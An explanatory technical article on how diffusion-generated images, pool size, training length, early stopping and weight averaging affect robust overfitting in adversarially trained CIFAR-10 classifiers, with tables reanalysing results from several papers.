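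### Selecting the most confident images

Rebuffi's team and Wang's team each sampled five million images and kept one million. They scored every image by the confidence of a non-robust WRN-28-10 and selected the 100,000 highest-scoring images in each class, which for Wang's team was the top 20 percent.

The filter removes images with doubtful labels, but it also removes good images that are hard to classify. If Dong and colleagues are right that one-hot labels on hard images cause robust overfitting, removing those images might also reduce it. This is uncertain, because an image that is easy for a standard classifier can still lie close enough to a class boundary for an attack to push it across.

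The two 2021 papers differ on whether the DDPM images were filtered. Gowal and colleagues write that they did not filter them and sampled until they had 100,000 per class. They also report training for 400 epochs, while Rebuffi and colleagues report 800. But both papers list the same accuracies for networks trained on DDPM images: 85.97 percent clean and 60.73 percent robust for the WRN-28-10, and 86.94 and 63.58 percent for the WRN-70-16. These are almost certainly the same networks, and if so, at least one of the descriptions is wrong. Comparing the papers therefore doesn't show what the filter does, and the number of passes over each image in these runs is uncertain by a factor of two.

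Wang and colleagues filtered only their pool of one million generated images and kept every image in the larger pools. The one-million and five-million pools therefore differ in selection as well as size.

Filtering can also bring in outside data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a study of certified robustness, meaning robustness that is mathematically guaranteed for every perturbation within the limit. The researchers filtered one million generated images with a model trained on 940 million images. The selected images therefore depend on far more than the original training set, even if the diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10.

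### Mixing original and generated images

Generating new images during classifier training would be slow, so researchers prepare the pool beforehand. They then fill a fixed share of every batch with original images and the rest with generated ones. At an original-to-generated ratio of 0.3, a batch of 1,024 contains about 307 original and 717 generated images. Gowal and colleagues write the resulting objective as

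$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_{\text{NR}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ is the original training set, $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ the distribution of generated images, $S$ the set of allowed perturbations and $f_{\text{NR}}$ the non-robust labelling classifier. With a class-conditional model, the requested class replaces $f_{\text{NR}}(x)$. The mixing factor $\alpha$ is the original-to-generated ratio. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting it to 0 trains on generated images only.

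The formula uses cross-entropy, but on CIFAR-10 all three teams train with TRADES on both original and generated images. Wang and colleagues use a ten-step attack with a step size of 2/255, a TRADES weight $\beta$ of 5, weight averaging and label smoothing. In their tests with one million generated images, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 62.32 to 63.35 percent. Raising it to 8 lowered robust accuracy to 63.19 percent and clean accuracy from 91.12 to 90.25 percent.

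A higher $\alpha$ brings the training data closer to the real distribution but adds less that is new, so the best value depends on the quality of the generator. Gowal and colleagues tested a very crude generator by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the images of each class and sampling extremely blurry pictures from it. These pictures helped most when 80 percent of each batch was original, and even then improved robust accuracy by only 0.93 points. They also proved that accurate labels, no contradictions between neighbouring images and some chance of sampling every kind of realistic image would be enough for a network of unlimited capacity. A network of limited capacity has to use its capacity on realistic images, so the match between the pool and the real distribution matters more.

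Diffusion images are good enough to make up most of each training batch. In both 2021 papers, a WRN-28-10 trained only on one million DDPM images was more robust than one trained only on the 50,000 originals, though a mixture was better than either. Wang and colleagues found that a 0.3 share of original images worked best with one million generated images, and they use 0.2 for larger pools. The evidence for 0.2 is thin. With five million images, it beat 0.3 by 0.05 to 0.20 points under AutoAttack in three comparisons, but the standard deviation of robust accuracy over five repeats of the same run was 0.12 points.

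Some researchers add generated images to the batch instead of replacing original ones. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) adds 768 generated images to each batch of 256 original ones, for a total of 1,024. If an epoch still means one pass through the original images, it takes four times as much computation.

### Epochs and passes per image

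Each epoch still processes 50,000 images, so a ratio of 0.3 means 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images per epoch. With the same batch size and number of epochs, a run with 50 million generated images takes as many weight updates as a run with none. A larger pool therefore adds no training time, but each generated image appears in training less often.

Let $E$ be the number of epochs, $r$ the original-to-generated ratio and $M$ the pool size. The run processes $50{,}000\,E$ images, of which a share $1-r$ comes from the pool and a share $r$ from the 50,000 originals. Dividing by the number of images in each source gives

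$$\text{passes per generated image} = \frac{50{,}000\,E\,(1-r)}{M}, \qquad \text{passes per original image} = E\,r$$

A 400-epoch run with one million generated images and a ratio of 0.3 processes 20 million images. Of these, 14 million are generated, so the run makes 14 passes over each generated image. The other 6 million are originals, which gives 120 passes over each original, compared with 400 in the same run without generated images. These settings are common. Wang and colleagues use them in most of their smaller experiments, and *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) still uses the same ratio and number of epochs on CIFAR-10, with one million DDPM images.

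The figures are averages, since some images may come up more often than others. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,024 training images for early stopping, which raises the passes per remaining original from 120 to about 122. On each pass, the network receives a freshly attacked version of the image, usually with a different random crop or flip.

The formula also shows when a pool is larger than a run can use. A 400-epoch run at a ratio of 0.3 draws 14 million generated images, an average of 0.7 passes through a pool of 20 million. If the images are drawn independently at random, about half of the pool never appears in training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, instead match the pool to the length of the run, so that the network sees each image only once, with rare exceptions. Their runs on 5 to 100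 million images correspond to 100 to 2,000 epochs.

Generating a large pool of images can take longer than training on it. Wang and colleagues needed about 11 hours on four A100 GPUs to sample five million images, which implies about 109 hours for 50 million. Training a WRN-28-10 on the larger pool for 1,600 epochs takes about 92 hours, also on four A100s, at their average of 3.45 minutes per epoch. Other researchers can skip the generation step by reusing a released pool.

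Enlarging the pool doesn't reduce the number of passes over the original images. In the 400-epoch example, the network sees each original 120 times whether the pool holds one million images or 50 million. Lowering the ratio to 0.2 reduces this to 80, and shortening the run reduces it further. If the network still memorizes some training images, those images are therefore most likely to be originals.

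## Measured effect of pool size and training length

Nearly all measurements of how many extra images are needed to stop robust overfitting come from one setting, a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. In 2021 Rebuffi and colleagues plotted robust accuracy during training with and without extra images. In 2023 Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images and the length of training, and recorded accuracy at the best and last checkpoints.

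### Real photographs and three generators

Rebuffi and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold two-thirds of the way through training and tracked test accuracy under PGD-40. With only the 50,000 original images, robust accuracy jumped at the cut and began to fall shortly afterwards. When they added 500,000 machine-labelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, like those Rice and colleagues had used, the fall disappeared. They didn't use weight averaging for these curves, so it doesn't explain the difference.

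The recipe for added data runs for 800 epochs and takes 70 percent of each batch from the extra images, or about 56 passes over each extra image. Scores under a mixture of AutoAttack and another targeted attack also rose, from 54.44 to 63.05 percent for the WRN-28-10 and from 57.17 to 65.88 percent for the WRN-70-16. These scores come from early-stopped networks, so they show a higher peak but don't measure any decline after it.

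Rebuffi and colleagues then replaced the photographs with a pool of one million images from each of three generators, all trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The generators were the DDPM, a generative adversarial network called BigGAN, and a variational autoencoder called VDVAE. Only the DDPM images stopped robust accuracy from falling after the learning-rate cut.

The DDPM images were also the most realistic by the usual measure, Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values mean a closer match, and the DDPM had an FID of 3.28, compared with 11.07 for BigGAN and 36.88 for VDVAE. Rebuffi and colleagues also took 10,000 images from each source and found each image's nearest neighbour, by perceptual similarity, among 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and the rest of its own sample. If a source's images mostly have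 each other as nearest neighbours, they are either unlike real images or too similar to one another.

| Source | Nearest neighbour in training set (%) | In test set (%) | In its own sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images (real) | 30.12 | 29.20 | 40.68 |
| DDPM | 21.79 | 20.16 | 58.05 |
| BigGAN | 11.53 | 10.51 | 77.96 |
| VDVAE | 6.71 | 5.76 | 87.53 |

At the best ratio of original to generated images for each generator, DDPM images raised the final robust accuracy by 6.29 points, BigGAN images by 1.55 and VDVAE images by 1.07. So a million extra images are not enough if they are poor. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because Rebuffi and colleagues tuned the ratio separately for each generator, so the three networks may have seen the original images different numbers of times. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using one diffusion model and changing only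 the number of sampling steps. One million images gave a robust accuracy between 57 and 58 percent with five steps (FID 35.54), and 63.35 percent under AutoAttack with twenty steps (FID 1.82).

### Pool size

Rebuffi and colleagues published the decline as curves. Wang and colleagues reported numerical values from training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512, an original-to-generated ratio of 0.3 and pools of 50,000 to 50 million EDM images. They used weight averaging throughout, but the run without generated images still showed a large decline. They report the best-last gaps with the opposite sign from the one used here. The number of passes is calculated from the ratio and the number of epochs.

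| Generated images | Passes per generated image | Best epoch | PGD-40 best-last gap | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) | AutoAttack best-last gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91 | 9.19 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 6.94 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 4.90 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 1.37 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | 0.16 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
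| 1 million | 14 | 394 | 0.17 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 395 | 0.00 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 396 | 0.07 | 64.19 | 64.28 | −0.09 |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 399 | 0.08 | 64.27 | 64.16 | 0.11 |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 395 | 0.12 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

A pool no bigger than the original training set removes about a quarter of the decline, and 200,000 images remove most of it. With 500,000 or more images, the best and last checkpoints are practically the same. The best epoch moves later as the pool grows, which would also happen if the larger pool only postponed the decline.

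Generated images prevent the decline and also raise peak accuracy. At the last checkpoint, 500,000 of them raise AutoAttack accuracy by 17.48 points, from 45.29 to 62.77 percent. Early stopping without generated images would have recovered 9.08 of those points by keeping the network from epoch 91. The other 8.40 points come from a higher peak, which early stopping can't provide.

The best AutoAttack accuracy also keeps rising after the late-training decline has disappeared, gaining another 1.77 points between 500,000 and 50 million images. Some of this gain may not be due to pool size, because 0.70 points come from the step from the filtered one-million pool to the unfiltered five-million pool, which changes the filtering as well as the size. The paper attributes the small gains from larger pools to the network's limited capacity. But a 400-epoch run is too short to sample most of the images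 in a 50-million pool, whatever the network's capacity.

Clean accuracy also improves, from 84.55 percent at the best checkpoint without generated images to 91.13 percent with a million. This benefit seems to depend on the training being adversarial. In *Adversarial Training with Synthesized Data*, Bayat and Rish (2024) found that synthesized data helped adversarial training significantly but did not help ordinary training. They attribute the trade-off between robustness and generalization in adversarial training to robust overfitting, and propose synthesized data as a remedy. Ordinary training has no comparable decline. Similarly, Rebuffi and colleagues cite an earlier result in which adding BigGAN images to ordinary training on ImageNet improved top-5 accuracy by only 0.2 percent. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust classification needs far more examples than clean classification,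 also suggests that extra data would help adversarial training more.

Wang and colleagues also measured the robust generalization gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images. Without generated images, the gap at the last epoch was probably a little over 50 points. Robust accuracy on test images was 46.47 percent under PGD-40, and the training loss was approaching zero, which suggests that the network classified almost all of its attacked training images correctly. Wang and colleagues reported a gap of nearly 60 points, but that test accuracy allows a gap of at most 53.5. As the pool grew, robust accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images, though some gap remained with every pool.

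### Training length

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed the pool at 20 million images and trained for 400 to 2,400 epochs, with a batch size of 2,048 and an original-to-generated ratio of 0.2. Each length was a separate run with its own cosine learning-rate schedule. They also trained without generated images for 400 and 800 epochs.

| Generated images | Epochs | Passes per generated image | Passes per original image | Best epoch | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) | AutoAttack best-last gap |
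|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | – | 400 | 86 | 54.57 | 44.89 | 9.68 |
| None | 800 | – | 800 | 88 | 53.13 | 44.58 | 8.55 |
| 20 million | 400 | 0.8 | 80 | 370 | 63.69 | 63.84 | −0.15 |
| 20 million | 800 | 1.6 | 160 | 755 | 65.66 | 65.63 | 0.03 |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 2.4 | 240 | 1,154 | 66.31 | 66.60 | −0.29 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 3.2 | 320 | 1,593 | 67.14 | 67.10 | 0.04 |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 4.0 | 400 | 1,978 | 67.22 | 67.17 | 0.05 |
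| 20 million | 2,400 | 4.8 | 480 | 2,358 | 67.31 | 67.30 | 0.01 |

The paper lists an AutoAttack difference of +0.03 for the 800-epoch run with generated images. In its convention, a positive difference means the last checkpoint was better, but the two accuracies listed beside it give −0.03, so the sign is a misprint.

Without generated images, doubling the training length lowered the best AutoAttack accuracy by 1.44 points. Robust accuracy peaked at epoch 86 in one run and epoch 88 in the other, even though these were very different points in the two learning-rate schedules. In the runs of Rice and colleagues, the peak came immediately after an abrupt learning-rate cut. These two runs had no such cut, and the timing of the peak seems to follow the number of times the network had seen the images, although two runs are too few to be sure.

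With 20 million generated images, the last checkpoint improves with every increase in training length, from 63.84 percent at 400 epochs to 67.30 percent at 2,400. The first 400 additional epochs add 1.79 points, the next 400 add 0.97, the next 400 add 0.50, and the final 800 add 0.20. Those final 800 epochs take about 46 hours on four A100 GPUs.

This experiment weakens the capacity explanation for the results with larger pools. The same network, with the same 20 million images, gained more than three points when it trained for longer, so at 400 epochs it hadn't reached the limit of what it could learn from them. The change in batch size and ratio doesn't explain the gain, because the 400-epoch run here finished at 63.84 percent, slightly below the 64.16 percent in the pool-size experiment. Wang and colleagues describe the short runs as robust underfitting because the last checkpoint was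 0.15 points better than the best one, but the improvement with longer training is stronger evidence of underfitting.

In the 2,400-epoch run, the network saw each original image 480 times, more often than in the 400-epoch run without generated images, which lost 9.68 points. Frequent repetition of the originals therefore doesn't cause a decline when they make up only a fifth of each batch. Even in the longest run, the network saw each generated image fewer than five times, so the results don't show what would happen after fifty passes over a pool of 20 million.

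### Noise and the choice of checkpoint

Gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little unless they exceed the variation between identical runs. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.12 points for that variation, and Rebuffi and colleagues found 0.39 points in ten runs without added data. The nine-point decline without generated images is far larger than either deviation. From 500,000 images on, the AutoAttack gaps in the pool-size experiment lie between −0.15 and 0.11 points (0.11 points is 11 of the 10,000 test images), about the size expected from noise.

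The comparison is approximate because the best and last checkpoints come from the same run and share much of its random variation, so the difference between them should vary less than the difference between two separate runs. The largest gap in the training-length experiment, 0.29 points at 1,200 epochs, is more than twice the standard deviation, but in that case the last checkpoint was better. The other five gaps are 0.15 points or less, and none of them is a sign of decline.

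The two experiments also define the best checkpoint differently. In the pool-size experiment, the best PGD-40 accuracy is the highest the network reached on the test images at any epoch, so the PGD-40 gap can never be negative and is biased upwards. AutoAttack is too slow to run after every epoch, so Wang and colleagues ran it only on the last checkpoint and on the one they selected with held-out images. In the training-length experiment, they used held-out images to select the best checkpoint for both attacks.

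Wang and colleagues held out the first 1,024 images of the CIFAR-10 training set and attacked them with PGD-40 after every epoch. Rebuffi and colleagues used the same attack on the same number of images. Each image accounts for about 0.1 points, so the procedure catches a decline of several points but can't reliably rank late checkpoints that differ by 0.1 or 0.2 points. That is probably why it sometimes picked a checkpoint slightly worse than the last one.

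A subtler problem is that the generator had probably been trained on the 1,024 held-out images. Wang and colleagues sampled from a published EDM checkpoint for CIFAR-10 and do not say that these images were kept out of its training. Other researchers had already trained and released the model, so it almost certainly learned from all 50,000 training images. The same applies to the published DDPM that Rebuffi and colleagues used. If a generator closely reproduces some of its training images, near-copies of the held-out images can enter the generated pool, and the classifier would be trained on them. Its held-out robust accuracy would then keep rising after its test accuracy had started to fall, so early stopping would choose a checkpoint that is too late, and the measured gap would be smaller than the true one.

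Two pieces of evidence suggest that this did little harm. First, in the nearest-neighbour test of Rebuffi and colleagues, 21.79 percent of the DDPM images were closest to a training image and 20.16 percent to a test image. A generator that mostly copied its training images would produce a much larger gap. For images blended by mixup, the figures were 95.93 and 0.32 percent. The small gap for the DDPM could reflect a little copying, and the EDM may differ. Second, the PGD-40 column of the pool-size experiment doesn't depend on the held-out images. It reports the highest test accuracy at any epoch, and with 500,000 or more images, accuracy at the last epoch is never more than 0.17 points below that peak.

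The training-length experiment lacks this safeguard because both of its best accuracies rely on the held-out images. The longest runs could therefore have had a peak that the held-out images did not reveal. But any such peak would have to be small, because each longer run ended at a higher accuracy than the one before.

### Other datasets, networks and limits

Wang and colleagues report both the best and the last checkpoint only for CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10 at the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 8/255. For CIFAR-100, SVHN, TinyImageNet, the $\ell_2$ limit of 128/255 and the WRN-70-16, they report a single accuracy, which is for the best checkpoint because they stop early by default. Their claim that EDM images eliminate robust overfitting is therefore based on one combination of dataset, network and limit.

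What the other settings do show is that larger pools and longer runs together keep improving the best checkpoint:

| Dataset and limit | Network | AutoAttack with 1 million images (%) | AutoAttack with 50 million images (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 63.35 | 67.17 | 3.82 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 65.54 | 70.69 | 5.15 |
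| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | WRN-28-10 | 79.98 | 83.63 | 3.65 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | WRN-70-16 | 81.16 | 84.86 | 3.70 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 35.65 | 38.83 | 3.18 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 38.69 | 42.67 | 3.98 |
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 61.85 | 64.01 | 2.16 |

The runs with one million images lasted 400 epochs (800 on SVHN) and those with 50 million lasted 1,600 or 2,000, so the gains combine the effects of a larger pool and a longer run. The batch size also changed. In a separate test with five million images, raising it from 128 to 2,048 increased AutoAttack accuracy from 63.90 to 65.50 percent. Accuracy in that test was 65.21 percent with a batch size of 512, but the pool-size experiment reports 64.05 percent for what should be the same settings. Some unstated setting must have differed, so it is safer to compare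 results within one of these experiments than between them.

The WRN-70-16 gains more than the WRN-28-10 in all three settings where Wang and colleagues trained both, most clearly on CIFAR-10 at the $\ell_\infty$ limit. This supports their view that capacity limits how much a network can learn from a very large pool. But a bigger network can also memorize more. One accuracy per run isn't enough to tell whether the WRN-70-16 still declines with a million images, as the WRN-28-10 does with 100,000.

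### Longer runs and scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues extended the training-length experiment to a much larger scale in 2024. They trained eight wide residual networks, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of seven different qualities. Because almost every image appears only once, the size of the pool and the length of the run are the same thing. They fitted the robust test loss with

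$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $E'$ the loss that remains however large both become. The constants $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the FID of the generated images. The test loss here is the TRADES loss under a 40-step PGD attack.

In this formula, more images can only lower the loss. The formula predicted the results well even for two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit, as one would expect if longer training on fresh, good-quality images does no harm. It failed when they included their worst images, which had an FID of 35.54. For those they needed a second formula, in which poor quality cancels the benefit of more images. They describe this as overfitting that happens sooner on low-quality data, but it differs from robust overfitting because the loss in their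 formula levels off and never rises, and the network cannot have memorized images it saw once. The network learns the generator's errors, and more images from the same generator don't correct them.

The fits also suggest that with good images, the best network size and number of images both grow roughly as the square root of the available computation. With the worst images, most extra computation should go into a larger network, since more images help so little. By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Within the same training budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 on more images. It has 79 million parameters, less than a third as many as the WRN-70-16, and reached 71.59 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69 percent for the larger network.

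Their best network, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71 percent. That equals 10,000 epochs, about four times the longest run of Wang and colleagues. One in eight samples was an original CIFAR-10 image, so the network saw each original about 1,250 times. Another run without the originals still reached 71.7 percent.

### Early stopping in later recipes

Wang and colleagues concluded that early stopping matters less with generated data, but they kept it as a default because it is effective without such data and makes no difference with it. Later researchers have said little about it. Bartoldson and colleagues follow Wang and colleagues' training approach, but the settings they list do not include early stopping. Huang and colleagues (2026) state that they use exactly the same setup as Wang and colleagues for wide residual networks, which would include early stopping, but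 they don't mention it.

Huang and colleagues name two other recipes built on the same framework. *Decoupled Kullback–Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2024) modifies the TRADES loss, and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Juntao Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The shared framework doesn't establish whether either team stops training early. Early stopping would hardly affect their results for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, since the gap in the experiments of Wang and colleagues never exceeded 0.3 points once the pool was large. There is no such measurement for the vision transformers.

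Comparisons by Huang and colleagues show that other improvements to adversarial training add less when the pool is large. Without generated images, the loss function of Cui and colleagues raised AutoAttack accuracy on a WRN-34-10 from 55.27 to 57.15 percent. With 20 million generated images and 2,400 epochs, it raised accuracy on a WRN-28-10 from 67.31 to 67.75 percent. Huang and colleagues' own method, which trains the classifier to match the internal features of the diffusion model, gained 2.44 points without generated images, 0.74 with one million and 0.55 with 20 million. The networks differ between these cases, but the pattern resembles the earlier result for weight perturbation, which helped much less when the network already had extra photographs. Some of the gain from these methods on 50,000 images probably comes from reducing overfitting, which a large pool does anyway.

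Measuring the best-last gap would be most useful on ImageNet, because Rice and colleagues found their largest declines there. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks on ImageNet for 100 epochs at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, with and without four million generated images. With the generated images, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 49.40 to 54.34 percent for a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and from 51.62 to 54.88 percent for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They report one accuracy per setting, so the gain could come from a higher peak, a smaller decline or both.

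## Weight averaging with generated data

Wang and colleagues found that a network trained on enough generated images stopped overfitting, but they always evaluated a running average of its weights. Averaging makes a network more robust even without extra images, so it might explain part of the network's robustness. It doesn't explain why overfitting stopped, because averaging alone does not stop robust overfitting, and diffusion images stop it without averaging. It is harder to say how much averaging adds to the robustness of a network trained on diffusion images.

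### The averaging rule

Each training step updates the network's weights $\theta$ using one batch of images. Weight averaging keeps a second copy, $\theta'$, and after every step applies

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

where the decay rate $\tau$ is slightly below 1. Researchers evaluate $\theta'$ but never train with it, so $\theta$ goes through the same values whether or not anyone keeps the average. Written out over many steps, the rule becomes

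$$\theta'_t = (1-\tau)\big(\theta_t + \tau\,\theta_{t-1} + \tau^2\,\theta_{t-2} + \dots\big)$$

Weights from $k$ steps ago count $\tau^k$ times as much as the latest ones. This factor falls to about 37 percent after $1/(1-\tau)$ steps, so the most recent $1/(1-\tau)$ steps make up about 63 percent of the average. That number of steps is a convenient measure of how far back the average reaches. With 50,000 images per epoch, it converts to epochs as follows.

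| Decay rate | Steps covered | Epochs, batch size 512 | Epochs, batch size 1,024 | Epochs, batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9925 | 133 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10.2 | 20.5 | 41.0 |

At the same decay rate, the average covers four times as many epochs with a batch size of 2,048 as with 512. Wang and colleagues use a decay rate of 0.995, so their average covers about 2 epochs in the pool-size experiment and 8 in the training-length experiment.

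### Why averaging does not stop the decline

Robust accuracy falls for much longer than these windows. In the 400-epoch run of Wang and colleagues without generated images, the best epoch was the 91st, about 30,000 steps before the end. With a decay rate of 0.995, weights from the first 91 epochs make up less than one part in $10^{65}$ of the final average, and with 0.999 they would make up less than one part in $10^{13}$.

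A much slower decay wouldn't help. The decay rate would have to be about 0.99998 for half of the final average to come from the first 91 epochs. If the average starts from the network's random initial weights, those weights would then make up about 41 percent of the final average.

The averaged weights follow the latest weights a few epochs behind, so when the latest weights overfit, the average does too. Rebuffi and colleagues plotted this for a WRN-28-10 trained on the original CIFAR-10 images, with a decay rate of 0.999. Averaging improved robust accuracy under PGD-40, but the averaged network's robust accuracy still declined after the learning-rate cut, though more slowly.

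The baseline of Wang and colleagues, trained without generated images, shows a larger decline. Its weights were apparently averaged too, since the decay rate of 0.995 is listed among the general training settings rather than for individual runs. Its accuracy under PGD-40 still fell 9.19 points between the best and last epochs. Rice and colleagues, who did not average weights, reported a drop of 8.2 points with the same architecture. The loss functions, schedules and attacks differ, but the comparison gives no sign that averaging protected the last checkpoint.

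### Equally good checkpoints with different errors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combine averaging with softened labels in *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening* and argue that averaging leads to a flatter loss surface. Rebuffi and colleagues add a second explanation, that the average works like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. An ensemble does best when its members are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore hypothesized that averaging helps more when robust accuracy holds steady from one checkpoint to the next than when it falls.

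To show that ensembles help, Rebuffi and colleagues trained two networks separately and averaged their predictions. They first used the standard augmentation, padding and cropping, which adds a border to an image and cuts out a random patch of the original size. The pair reached 55.69 percent robust accuracy under a mixture of AutoAttack and another targeted attack, compared with 54.44 percent for one network. With CutMix, which replaces part of an image with a piece of another, the pair reached 56.35 percent, 3.82 points more than one network trained with CutMix. They conclude that CutMix makes separate runs more diverse.

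The two gains are not comparable, though, because their baselines differ. The gain with padding and cropping is measured against a network with weight averaging, which scored 54.44 percent, while the CutMix gain implies a single network at 52.53 percent, about five points below the averaged CutMix network. Measured against an unaveraged network, which scored 53.66 percent, the gain with padding and cropping would be 2.03 points instead of 1.25. The difference between the two augmentations would then be smaller but would not disappear.

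Combining the predictions of many networks is expensive, and averaging weights is a cheap substitute. If a network's output changed linearly with its weights over the range covered by the average, then averaging the weights of several checkpoints would give exactly the average of their outputs:

$$f\Big(x;\ \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k \theta_k\Big) = \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k f(x;\theta_k)$$

Rebuffi and colleagues rely on earlier findings that adversarially trained networks are locally linear, and do not test the equation directly.

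They tested whether checkpoints from one run make different mistakes. They took three snapshots of a CutMix run without weight averaging, after the learning-rate cut, when robust accuracy was flat. The snapshots classified about the same number of test images correctly under attack, but each misclassified an average of 888 images, out of 10,000, that the other two got right. A majority vote would correct these errors but would miss images that only one snapshot gets right. The gain would be smaller in practice, because an attacker can design one perturbation against the whole ensemble. They give this count only for CutMix, so it doesn't show whether snapshots of an overfitting run differ less.

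### Evidence from image augmentation

Researchers can use augmentation to test the hypothesis without extra data, because only some methods prevent the decline in robust accuracy. Models trained without weight averaging lost robust accuracy under PGD-40 after the learning-rate cut when they used Cutout or padding and cropping, but their accuracy stayed flat with MixUp or CutMix. MixUp's best checkpoint was clearly worse than the best one from padding and cropping, while CutMix's was about equal.

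With weight averaging, networks trained with MixUp and CutMix kept improving to the end of training, apart from a dip just after the learning-rate cut, when the average mixed very different weights. MixUp overtook padding and cropping by about one point of robust accuracy under the AutoAttack mixture, and CutMix overtook them by about three. This also explains why Rice and colleagues had found that augmentation was no better than early stopping. Augmentation did not improve the best checkpoint by itself, but it made averaging more useful.

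The gains from averaging in this work and the earlier preprint were measured on a WRN-28-10 under the AutoAttack mixture, with a decay rate of 0.999 and early stopping.

| Augmentation | Decline without averaging? | Gain from averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 7.47 |
| Padding and cropping | Yes | 0.78 |
| Cutout | Yes | 2.05 |
| CutMix, fixed patch size | No | 3.14 |
| MixUp | No | Up to 5.79 |

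The last four rows fit the hypothesis. The MixUp figure is the largest gain among several blending strengths, so it overstates the typical gain. Steady accuracy alone isn't enough for a good result, since MixUp gained more from averaging than CutMix did but still performed worse.

The first row doesn't fit, because networks trained without any augmentation should overfit the most, yet averaging raised their robust accuracy from 42.27 to 49.74 percent. Rebuffi and colleagues report these two figures without discussing the difference. A network without augmentation may reach its best accuracy early, while the learning rate is still high and single checkpoints vary a lot. Averaging would then remove noise from the best checkpoint, regardless of any later overfitting. If so, the benefit of averaging depends on the learning rate as well as on whether accuracy is holding steady.

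### How long to average

A more direct test is to change only the decay rate. A longer average should always help if checkpoints are equally good, but should eventually hurt if later checkpoints are worse. Rebuffi and colleagues found both patterns with a WRN-28-10. CutMix did best at a decay rate of 0.999, the highest they tried, which averages over about ten epochs. Padding and cropping did best at 0.9925, which averages over less than one and a half epochs.

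The test supports the hypothesis because it keeps the training recipe fixed and changes only the weight average. The exact best decay rate for padding and cropping is less reliable. Repeat runs of that recipe vary by about 0.4 points, and the researchers trained only two networks per setting, so neighbouring decay rates may be indistinguishable.

This result suggests that networks trained with extra data, whose accuracy holds steady, should benefit from a longer average than networks trained without it, but the recipes use a shorter one. In their preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues use a decay rate of 0.999 without extra data and 0.995 with it. Because the batch size also rises from 512 to 1,024, the average covers about 10 of 400 epochs in the first case and 4 of 800 in the second. Gowal and colleagues also use 0.995 with DDPM images, and so do Wang and colleagues with EDM images, even for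 2,400 epochs, when the average covers about 0.3 percent of the run.

### Generated images with and without averaging

Separating the effects of added images and weight averaging would require training four networks with the same recipe, using both, either one alone, or neither. Rebuffi and colleagues come closest to this experiment. They plotted all four combinations with 500,000 real photographs as the added images, and averaging raised robust accuracy under PGD-40 even though the unaveraged network no longer declined. Their comparison with DDPM images is incomplete. The table gives their results for a WRN-28-10, with final scores under the AutoAttack mixture where available.

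| Extra images | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | Declines after the cut (53.66 percent when stopped early) | Higher, with a slower decline (54.44 percent when stopped early) |
| 500,000 photographs | No decline | No decline, and higher (63.05 percent in the final recipe) |
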